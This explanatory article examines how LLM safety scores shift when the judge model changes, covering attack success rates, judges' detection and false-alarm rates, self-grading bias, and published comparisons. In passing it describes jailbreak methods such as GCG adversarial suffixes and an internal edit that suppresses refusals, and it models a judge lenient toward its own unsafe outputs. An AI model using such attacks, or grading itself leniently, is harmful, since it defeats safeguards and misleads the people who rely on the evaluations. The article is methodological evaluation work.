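# Comparing the safety of AI models when the judge model changes too

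## What is a judge model, and what does a safety score measure?

A safety test of a large language model measures how often the model's outputs break a stated rule about harm, such as a ban on helping someone write malware. Testers send the model a set of prompts, have each response labelled safe or unsafe, and publish the result as a percentage. In large tests, a second AI model now usually does the labelling. This model is the *judge*, and the model under test is the *subject*. AI companies tend to call the judge a "grader", while research papers often use the term "LLM-as-a-judge". The published percentage depends on both the subject and the judge, although readers usually treat it as a measure of the subject alone.

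### One test from start to finish

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark whose documentation sets out every step. The models it covers are now obsolete, but newer tests have the same basic structure. HarmBench starts with 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour. One asks for a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types) that starts running when a USB stick is plugged into the computer.

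An attack method then turns each description into test prompts. One such method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of odd characters that makes the subject more likely to comply when it follows the request. The subject answers each prompt with up to 512 tokens (word fragments). Finally the judge receives the answer together with the description of the behaviour, and returns 1 if the subject carried out the behaviour or clearly tried to, and 0 if not. The average of these verdicts is the *attack success rate*, the reported share of adversarial test requests that obtained an unsafe output:

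ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the tested model's answer, y is the behaviour and c is the judge. For GCG attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, the result was 31.8%.

Because of the phrase "clearly tried to", the HarmBench criteria count a keylogger that does not work as a success for the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the criteria this way to separate a subject's safety training from its skill at programming. A judge instructed to count only working code would have found fewer successes in the same answers.

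Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts where the model's response did not facilitate the harm. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%. Most of the gap came from prompts about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 would often refuse the explicit request and then give related details. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and it counted many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient rule would probably have narrowed the gap between the two models.

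The choice of prompts also affects the score. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-read the prompts from a well-known study of jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get a model past its safety training. They judged that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category. Seven were borderline, and two asked for nothing the policy forbids. A high "unsafe" rate on such prompts may be weak evidence that a model is unsafe, however good the judge is.

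### Why models do the grading, and which kinds

Testers still check other grading methods against human graders. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes human grading as the gold standard in quality but slow and expensive. It describes model graders as scalable and able to handle open-ended answers, provided someone calibrates them against humans. Anthropic's developer documentation advises avoiding human grading where possible.

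The size of recent tests explains the advice. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, gave 538 basic queries and 8,877 adversarial variants to each of the four subjects it tested, for a total of 37,660 responses. At one minute each, one person would need more than 600 hours to label them, and each new model would add more responses to label.

Simple computer checks are cheaper still, but they are fragile. Early jailbreak studies searched responses for stock refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that the attack success rate measured this way could shift by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the subject was allowed to write. Exact checks still suit a few narrow tasks, such as detecting copied text, which HarmBench does by comparing hashes (short codes computed from the text). For most other harms, testers choose among three kinds of judge.

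A judge can be an ordinary chat model that the tester gives a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on what counts as unsafe. The rubric is part of the judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) combined 37 models with five types of judge prompt and treated each combination as a separate judge.

A **trained safety classifier** is a model that the tester has trained further on labelled examples, solely to judge responses. The HarmBench judge is a version of Llama 2 13B Chat that Mazeika and colleagues trained in this way and checked against responses they had labelled by hand. They also tested judges on responses that open with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many judges from earlier studies failed on these. Another reason for training their own was that a company can change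 a closed model without warning, or withdraw it.

A judge can be a **panel** of several models that vote. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether changes in writing style get harmful requests past a model's safeguards, used three open-weight models as judges and took the majority label. It sent a response to human reviewers if there was no majority or if the response was flagged for uncertainty. Three votes between two labels always produce a majority, so most of these responses were presumably sent because of the flag.

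### True rates and reported rates

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge's verdict from the verdict the tester wants. They imagine an "oracle" that applies the stated criteria for unsafe output without error. The *true unsafe rate* (α) is the share of a subject's outputs that the oracle would label unsafe, and the *reported unsafe rate* (R) is the share that the judge labels unsafe. Nobody has an oracle, so researchers use a *human reference label*, a careful human verdict, to check the judge's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, used 6,442 human-verified samples for this purpose.

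In an invented example, a subject produces 100 outputs, and careful human labelling finds 20 of them unsafe. The judge scores each output from 0 to 1 for how unsafe it appears, and labels it unsafe if the score is 0.5 or higher.

| Judge's score | Judge's label | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | unsafe | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | unsafe | 6 | 6 | 12 |
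| 0.25 to 0.5 | safe | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| 0 to 0.25 | safe | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Total | | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The true unsafe rate α is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The judge labels 24 outputs unsafe, so the reported unsafe rate R is 24%. If the 100 prompts were attacks, a paper would report this 24% as the attack success rate.

The *detection rate*, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge labels unsafe, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of truly safe outputs that the judge labels unsafe, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The judge is wrong about 12 outputs, yet R is only four points above α because the four unsafe outputs it missed offset four of its eight false alarms. A reported rate close to the true rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

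Both error rates depend on where the tester puts the threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate unsafe from safe outputs across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the table it is about 0.90, treating scores within a row as tied. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUROC, but it does change the reported unsafe rate, which would fall to 12% at a threshold of 0.75 and rise to 51% at 0.25. Two testers could therefore use the same judge model, report the same AUROC, and publish very different safety scores.

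Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts count. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG on the same subject. The 89% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses was unsafe, while the 31% is based on a single response per prompt. With 392 tries, a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

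Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a subject never misbehaves, but the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one "successful" attack in 100 attempts is 63%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in its own jailbreak test, where both the subject and the grader must withstand every attack.

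### Three arrangements of judge and subject

People mostly use safety scores to compare models, such as one company's with another's, larger models with smaller ones, or this year's with last year's. When two scores differ, the cause could be the models being tested or the judging, depending in part on how the tester pairs judges with models.

A **fixed judge** scores every subject using the same version, prompt and threshold. Comparisons between developers usually use a fixed judge. HarmBench used one for 33 models, and *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* used the same panel for 31 models from 11 providers. A fixed judge can also be used to compare model sizes. Mazeika and colleagues tested six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family.

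Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee that the judge is independent of them. The HarmBench judge is a retrained version of Llama 2 13B Chat, which was also one of the models tested. The three judges on the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* panel come from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all of which had models in the test. Neither fact proves favouritism.

With **self-grading**, each model being tested scores its own outputs. In a comparison between model sizes, for example, the small model can label its outputs and the large model its own. The tester doesn't have to choose an outside judge, but the judge changes whenever the tested model does. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* lists a model grading itself or its relatives as a common fault in wellbeing evaluations.

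*MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests with text, images and other media, illustrates how much a safety score can depend on the choice of judge. Its developers considered two OpenAI models for the role, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. GPT-4o also generated the attacks and was one of the six models tested. Both candidates labelled the same 190 conversation turns under an identical prompt. GPT-4o labelled 23 of them (12.1%) "compliance", meaning that the tested model had done what the attacker asked. GPT-5.2 gave that label to nine (4.7%), all of which GPT-4o had also labelled "compliance".

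Both judges scored the same outputs, so the whole difference came from the judging. If the two figures had appeared in separate reports about different models, a reader would have concluded that one model was more than twice as safe as the other. *MUSE* uses GPT-5.2 as its judge because it was stricter about what counts as compliance and more independent. The comparison does not establish which judge was closer to the truth.

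With a **replaced judge**, the tester switches to a newer judge as models improve. This mostly affects comparisons between generations, because companies keep revising their tests. OpenAI used model-based graders for its GPT-5 system card and reported a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of responses without disallowed content. The main metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was a "safe completion rate", which covers the subject's actions as well as its words. In that card, OpenAI warns that readers should not generally treat scores from older cards as comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

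Companies can fix part of this problem by testing older models again. For one test of resistance to automated hackers, Anthropic upgraded the model that checks for cheating, removed two tasks and added seven. It then ran the revised test on four models, including three earlier ones, so those four results share a judge and a set of tasks. Figures from older cards differ from the new Fable 5.1 result in the judge and tasks used, as well as the model tested.

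Rerunning the older model can still leave the reason for a change in score unclear, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card illustrates. The company reports safety as a change from the previous model, and on text prompts the automated rate of policy violations rose by 1.17 percentage points over Gemini 3.6 Flash. Staff then read the flagged outputs and found them overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. From the published figure alone, the rise could mean that the newer model breaks the policy slightly more often in minor ways, or that its style of answering sets off more false alarms.

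## How can a change of judge look like a change in safety?

A reported unsafe rate counts both the unsafe outputs that the judge catches and the safe ones that it flags by mistake. If two models have different judges, both counts can differ even when the models behave identically. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity", because a score can change while the answers stay the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the risk to companies that monitor a product with an AI judge. A team that blames the product when the judge has changed may withdraw a healthy version, or ship a real fault if it makes the opposite mistake.

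### How the reported rate depends on the judge

Take a subject with a true unsafe rate of α. Out of every 100 outputs, 100 × α are truly unsafe, and the judge flags a share of them equal to its detection rate, TPR. The remaining 100 × (1 − α) are safe, and the judge flags a share of them equal to its false-alarm rate, FPR. Adding the two groups and dividing by 100 gives the reported unsafe rate:

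R = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

For the judge in the earlier table, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24, which matches its reported rate of 24%. R is an average over many possible samples, though, so the rate in any single test will be somewhat above or below it.

Epidemiologists have long used the same formula for imperfect blood tests. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, distinguish the share of people who test positive from the share who have the disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to AI judges and warn that some reported improvements may reflect judging errors rather than better models. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, with unsafe answers counted instead of correct ones.

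The reported rate can never fall outside the range between FPR and TPR. A subject that never misbehaves still gets a reported rate equal to the judge's false-alarm rate, and one that always misbehaves gets the detection rate. Somewhere in between, missed cases and false alarms cancel exactly. Lee and colleagues derive this crossover point, which in the terms used here is

α* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

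When a model's true unsafe rate is below the crossover, the judge reports too many unsafe outputs, and when it is above, too few. The crossover varies a lot between judges. A judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% has a crossover of 75%, so it would exaggerate the unsafe rate of nearly any real model. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% lowers the crossover to about 33%.

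### Splitting a reported difference into three parts

Suppose a company has an older model, A, and a newer and safer one, B. The true unsafe rate is 20% for A and 15% for B. The company uses self-grading, with the same written rubric for both models. A is a weak judge that detects only 50% of unsafe outputs, while B detects 90%. Both have a false-alarm rate of 5%. All these numbers are invented. With 2,000 test prompts per model, the average result would be:

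| | Model A (older) | Model B (newer, safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe outputs | 400 | 300 |
| Unsafe outputs the judge catches | 200 | 270 |
| Truly safe outputs | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| Safe outputs the judge flags by mistake | 80 | 85 |
| All flagged outputs | 280 | 355 |
| Reported unsafe rate | 14% | 17.75% |

B produced 100 fewer unsafe outputs than A but received 75 more flags. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that safety had worsened.

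To see where the 3.75-point rise comes from, imagine swapping the subject first and the judge second. If A had graded B's outputs with its usual error rates, it would have reported 0.50 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85, or 11.75%. Moving from A's outputs to B's under A's judging therefore lowers the reported rate by 2.25 points. Replacing A with B as the judge of those outputs then raises it by 6 points. The change of judge splits further into detection and false alarms, which gives a three-part formula:

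R_B − R_A = (TPR_A − FPR_A)(α_B − α_A) + α_B(TPR_B − TPR_A) + (1 − α_B)(FPR_B − FPR_A)

- **Behaviour:** (0.50 − 0.05) × (0.15 − 0.20) = −2.25 points
- **Detection:** 0.15 × (0.90 − 0.50) = +6 points
- **False alarms:** 0.85 × (0.05 − 0.05) = 0 points

Only the behaviour part reflects a difference between the models' outputs. It has the right sign here, but it is smaller than the true five-point improvement because A, as the judge, misses half of the unsafe behaviour.

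The size of each part depends on the order of the swaps. If the judge changes first, the behaviour part becomes −4.25 points and the detection part becomes +8, for the same total of 3.75. So there is no single correct figure for how many points the judging contributed. The behaviour part has the same sign in either order, as long as each judge flags unsafe outputs more often than safe ones.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, shows how large the judging parts can be. It compared an earlier and a later version of both Claude Opus and Gemini on identical submissions. The share of papers the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points in one comparison, on 183 papers, and by 53 points in the other, on 60. Running the same version again changed the verdict on five papers at most. Accepting a paper is a different task from labelling an output unsafe, but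 the same arithmetic applies. The papers did not change, so the behaviour part was zero and the whole drop came from the judge.

### When the newer model is lenient with itself

B's greater skill at judging made it look worse, but leniency toward its own outputs would make it look safer. Suppose B detects 90% of unsafe outputs in general but only 60% of its own. Its reported unsafe rate falls to 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85, or 13.25%. B now correctly appears safer than A, but the reported gap is only 0.75 points, while the true gap is five.

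The test ranked the models correctly only because two judging problems happened to offset each other. B still detects ten percentage points more of its own unsafe outputs than A does of its own, which adds 1.5 points to B's reported rate. The two models would tie if B were a little less lenient, and the test would exaggerate the improvement if B were much more lenient. The table below keeps A's reported rate at 14% and B's false-alarm rate at 5%, and varies only the share of its own unsafe outputs that B detects.

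| B's detection rate on its own outputs | B's reported rate | B minus A | Effect on the true gap of −5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.25% | −6.75 | inflated |
| 50% | 11.75% | −2.25 | shrunk |
| 60% | 13.25% | −0.75 | nearly hidden |
| 65% | 14% | 0 | hidden |
| 90% | 17.75% | +3.75 | reversed |

When both judges have the same false-alarm rate, the safer model looks worse if

(TPR_B − FPR) / (TPR_A − FPR) > α_A / α_B

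The order reverses when B's advantage in detecting unsafe outputs is proportionally larger than its advantage in avoiding them. Small true differences are therefore the easiest to reverse. If A's true rate had been 16%, B's reported rate would have overtaken A's at a detection rate of only 53%. The reported gap exceeds the true one only when there is a large error in the other direction. In this example, B would have to miss more than two thirds of its own unsafe outputs.

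Vaccine researchers face the same problem when doctors detect a disease more reliably in one group than in the other. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated this. When the test caught 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the typical odds ratio was 9% too high, which made the vaccine look weaker than it was. When the two detection rates were swapped, the typical odds ratio was 4% too low, which made the vaccine look stronger than it was.

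A tester cannot reliably predict whether a new judge will raise or lower the score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, examined five changes of model version, and each changed the judge's severity by more than chance would explain. The shifts differed in both size and direction, even between successive versions from one model family, so newer judges were not consistently stricter.

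Self-grading occurs in published tests. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real software vulnerabilities that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The model has to read a secret code stored outside the area it may access. Each tested model then judges whether its own attack used the intended flaw. The secret code limits how much self-grading can distort the result, because an attack that never obtained the code cannot count as a success, however lenient the judge. The judge can still change how many of the captured codes count. Most tests of harmful text have no such automatic check, so the score depends entirely on the judge's labels.

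### Giving both models the same judge

If one judge with the error rates of B's original judge, 90% detection and 5% false alarms, scores both models, A's reported rate becomes 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 22%, and B's stays at 17.75%. The order is right, and the reported gap is 4.25 points instead of the true five.

With equal error rates on both subjects, the detection and false-alarm parts vanish and the formula reduces to

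R_B − R_A = (TPR − FPR)(α_B − α_A)

Any judge better than chance then keeps the true order, but any imperfect judge shrinks the gap, and better judges shrink it less. If judge A had scored both models with its own error rates, the reported rates would have been 14% and 11.75%, again in the right order but less than half as far apart as the true rates.

This result is standard in medical statistics. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes *non-differential* misclassification, where the chance of a wrong label is the same in both groups, from *differential* misclassification, where the chance differs. Non-differential misclassification usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same pattern in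 studies that classify patients as responding or not responding to a treatment. Both of its case studies clearly underestimated the treatment's effect.

False alarms particularly distort safety comparisons expressed as ratios ("a third more unsafe outputs"). A's true rate is 1.33 times B's, but the shared judge's scores give a ratio of 1.24. If the judge had missed cases but raised no false alarms, the ratio would still have been 1.33. In the vaccine simulations too, missed cases alone barely affected the estimates when detection was equal in both groups, whereas a false-alarm rate of just 1% biased them by between 8% and 38% across the scenarios tested, always making the vaccine look less effective.

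All of this assumes that the shared judge makes errors at the same rate on both models' outputs. Researchers have found judges that don't, so using the same judge for both models only partly removes the confound.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still make one look less safe, so checking its accuracy on both is not enough to validate the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true unsafe rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge flags 76% of the first system's unsafe outputs and 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The expected reported unsafe rates are therefore 46% and 60%, a gap of 14 points.

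Counting the mistakes per 100 outputs shows what went wrong. On the first system the judge misses 12 unsafe outputs and raises 8 false alarms, so it flags four too few. On the second it misses 5 and raises 15 false alarms, so it flags ten too many. Both sets of mistakes add up to 20, which is why the accuracy is the same. Accuracy depends on the *sum* of the two kinds of mistake, while the error in the reported rate depends on the *difference* between them:

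R − α = FPR × (1 − α) − (1 − TPR) × α

If a judge mislabels 20 of every 100 outputs and the true rate of unsafe outputs is 50%, the reported rate could be anywhere from 30%, if every mistake is a missed unsafe output, to 70%, if every mistake is a safe output labeled unsafe.

Equal AUROC does not solve the problem either, because both pairs of error rates in the counterexample are possible with the same AUROC. A judge could separate safe from unsafe outputs equally well for both systems and still flag too few outputs from one and too many from the other, perhaps because one system's writing style raises the scores of all its outputs.

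Chouldechova and colleagues also point to a published jailbreak study in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. Under a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Each judge scored both models, so the judge was the same within each comparison. If each judge had made errors at equal rates on the two models, both judges would have kept the true order. Barring sampling noise, either at least one judge erred at different rates on the two models, or the judges applied different standards of success.

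### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Different standards are a separate problem from judging errors. To distinguish the two, Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory, which social scientists apply to quantities they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the underlying probability that an attack succeeds. Defining that probability requires exact criteria for success, a population of harmful requests, and rules about what the attacker may do. The test prompts stand in for the population, and the judge stands in for the criteria. From this they derive two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful.

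**Conceptual coherence** means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares one group's survival after three years with another's after two. Even perfect records of who died would not make that comparison meaningful. In safety testing, the comparison mentioned earlier between a single attempt and the best of 392 attempts has the same flaw.

**Measurement validity** means that the reported rates accurately measure those quantities. The comparison of models A and B meets the first condition, because both models faced the same prompts under the same rubric, but it lacks measurement validity because the judges applied that rubric with different error rates.

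Replacing the judge can break both conditions at once. Suppose B's developer had also rewritten the rubric so that malware counted as unsafe only if it worked. The true rates α_A and α_B would then refer to different rules, and the scores would not be comparable even if both judges were perfect. The three-part formula would not reveal this problem, because it assumes that α means the same thing for both models. OpenAI's warning that its policies, graders and datasets all change between system cards covers both kinds of failure.

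Chouldechova and colleagues give two examples to show that repeating an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures in English and French, though both should use the same definition of toxic speech. Conversely, a company that runs one benchmark on two versions of its system learns little if the newer version was trained on the benchmark's contents. By the same reasoning, two models scored by different judges can still have comparable scores if the judges' error rates match, but it is difficult to know whether they do.

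### Rare unsafe outputs and false alarms

The example so far uses high unsafe rates to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Current models often have far lower rates on direct harmful requests. Anthropic reports harmless response rates of 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 98.54% for Opus 5 with the system prompt used on the Claude.ai website, so the grader flagged about 0.5% and 1.5% of responses.

At such rates nearly all outputs are safe, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce most of the flags. If A's and B's true rates were ten times lower, at 2% and 1.5%, and each model graded itself with its original error rates, they would report 5.9% and 6.3%. About four fifths of the flagged outputs would be false alarms. The weights in the three-part formula explain why. When α_B is 1.5%, raising B's detection rate by 40 points adds only 0.6 points to its reported rate. Raising its false-alarm rate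 by one point adds almost one point, about twice the true gap between the models.

Even very specific tests can overestimate how common rare things are. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* simulated a laboratory test for many bacterial subtypes, each present in at most 3.8% of people. The test caught 80% of true cases, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.25%, yet most subtypes appeared more common than they were. The crossover point for such a test is about 1.2%, so any subtype rarer than that will look too common on average.

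A grader that flags only 0.5% of responses must have a very low false-alarm rate, since that rate cannot be much higher than the share of responses flagged. But the differences between models are also small. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by one percentage point on Claude.ai, and a false-alarm rate one point higher on Opus 5's responses could produce that gap by itself. There is no sign of this in the published percentages, but they are not enough to rule it out.

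### Why more test prompts do not help

A larger test reduces random error, the scatter that comes from having tried some prompts and not others, but it does not change the judge's error rates. This fits EFSA's definition of systematic error, which is error that would remain even in an infinitely large study.

Testing models A and B on more prompts makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The true difference is −5 points, but the average reported difference under self-grading is +3.75. The table gives the usual 95% confidence interval around that average for three test sizes.

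| Prompts per model | 95% interval for B minus A | Contains the true −5? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.4 to +13.9 | yes |
| 1,000 | +0.6 to +6.9 | no |
| 10,000 | +2.7 to +4.8 | no |

With 100 prompts the result is too vague to mislead anyone. With 1,000, a standard significance test would declare the safer model less safe.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the same failure in real data on how often one model's answers beat another's. The true win rates came from human labels for every comparison. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the uncorrected confidence intervals never contained the true win rate, but they nearly always did when GPT-5.2 judged the same model, because its errors happened to cancel out at that win rate. A tester without human labels could not have told the two cases apart.

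Lee and colleagues show that as a test grows without limit, the uncertainty from the choice of prompts disappears, leaving just the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Only outputs with human reference labels can reduce this remaining uncertainty.

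## How far do safety scores move when only the judge changes?

Researchers measure the effect of changing the judge by giving several judges the same outputs. Replacing the judge moved the reported unsafe rate by less than two percentage points in one comparison and by about fifty in another. The shift tends to be small when most outputs are plain refusals. It is larger when many outputs are borderline or when one of the judges is weak.

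### Four judges on 596 labelled responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 responses that HarmBench's developers had collected to check their own classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label as the human reference. One judge was the HarmBench classifier. The other three were small general-purpose models, which Gao gave a short rubric for deciding whether the response complied with the harmful request.

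Gao reports *recall*, or the detection rate, and *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe. The classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it caught nearly all unsafe outputs, but about one flag in six was a false alarm. The general models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The unsafe rate that each judge would have reported can be calculated from these figures.

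| Judge | Recall | Precision | Outputs flagged | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 270 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.810 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.940 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.889 | 18 | 3% |

A tester who used the smallest Qwen model as the judge would have reported an unsafe rate of 3%, when people found 45% of the same outputs unsafe. The tester could not have seen this problem from the judge's precision, because 16 of its 18 flags were correct. Its accuracy was 57%, only two percentage points higher than if it had labelled every output safe.

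The general models in this test were far weaker than those large developers use. Gao ran compressed versions on a single free graphics card and did not tune the prompt, so its wording may explain part of the low recall. The bottom rows are better read as a warning about unchecked judges than as an estimate for typical ones. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Phi-3.5-mini is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B but caught almost four times as many unsafe outputs.

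### Eight methods on the same attacks

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight scoring methods from published studies to the same responses from two older Llama models from Meta. The methods were a search for refusal phrases, three trained classifiers, and four prompts for GPT-4o. Wan also hand-labelled the 1,040 responses to the GCG attack and counted 48 (4.6%) as successes.

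All eight methods rejected 918 of these responses, presumably because most were plain refusals, and all eight accepted ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. The table compares four of the methods with the human labels.

| Method | Successes missed (of 48) | Extra responses flagged | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase search | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
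| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, came closest of these four to the human total of 4.6%, but only 13 of its 58 flags matched a human label.

In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier missed 7 of 270 unsafe responses and flagged too many outputs overall. Here it missed 21 of 48 and flagged too few. Most of the successes it missed on Llama 3 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The human labels also came from different people, who applied different criteria. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates from one published check will hold for a new set of outputs.

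The choice of method also changed which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%, and six of the eight methods put the two models within one percentage point of each other. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and that gap came largely from false alarms. OpenAI Moderation, which receives the response without the request, wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 responses, of which 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

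Larger differences were much harder to reverse. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits a model internally to suppress refusals. It was far more effective than GCG under all eight methods, although the gap varied from 58 to 91 points.

### When two judges report nearly the same score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found one of the closest matches between two judges in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They tried to make small models safer by training them on another model's refusals. To check their judge, GPT-4o, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rescore Llama 3 8B's 3,150 responses to harmful prompts in ten languages. The two judges' totals differed by 1.68 percentage points for "safe", 1.93 for "unsafe" and 3.36 for "invalid".

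These are differences between totals. Two judges can each flag 400 responses without flagging the same 400, so their agreement on individual responses may be lower than their agreement on totals. A gap of 1.93 points can also matter when the change being measured is small. Training raised Llama 3's unsafe rate from 12.5% to 13.9%, with GPT-4o judging both times. GPT-4o labelled fewer responses unsafe than Haiku did, so switching to Haiku for the second measurement would have more than doubled the apparent rise. Training raised Gemma 2 2B's unsafe rate by 16.6 points, which is too much for a judging difference of this size to hide.

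*VEILED-SH* (2026), a test of 2,001 prompts about self-harm, also found fairly close agreement. Three judges scored the same responses against written policies for how a model should reply. The share of responses that fully followed the policy differed between judges by 0.5 to 7.8 points, depending on the system and the policy. Dropping any one judge changed the average by at most 2.13 points and left the order of the systems broadly the same. A detailed policy probably helped, because it left less room for interpretation.

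Agreement between AI judges does not show that they are right. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether models noticed the gap or gave a confident answer anyway. On a sample of 50 answers, all four AI judges approved the same 31. The stricter of two independent clinicians, who did not know which model wrote each answer, approved only 74% of those 31.

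### What judges agree and disagree about

Judges agree most on what a response states explicitly, such as a refusal. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges the same responses and asked separate questions about each one, including whether the model had refused and whether the response was safe. Some prompts concerned overt harms such as violence. Others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

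Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between the judges, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the English responses about overt harm, alpha was 0.90 for refusal and 0.60 for safety. On regulated advice and decisions, alpha for safety was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, even though the judges gave matching labels 74% of the time.

Raw agreement between judges can be high by chance when one label is very common. Two judges who each label 95% of outputs safe at random will agree on 90.5% of them. Current models often give mostly safe responses in safety tests, so 90% agreement between two judges may be weak evidence that either can recognise an unsafe output.

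Much of the disagreement about advice arose because the judges applied different standards for what counts as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these responses unsafe, on the stated grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges labelled most of them safe. In the multilingual jailbreak test, however, the unsafe rate from Haiku's labels was within two points of the rate from GPT-4o's, so whether a judge is an outlier depends partly on the task.

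Language had a smaller effect. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the responses about overt harm, alpha for safety fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Individual judges were also inconsistent across translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, citing a lack of warnings, though the English version lacked them too.

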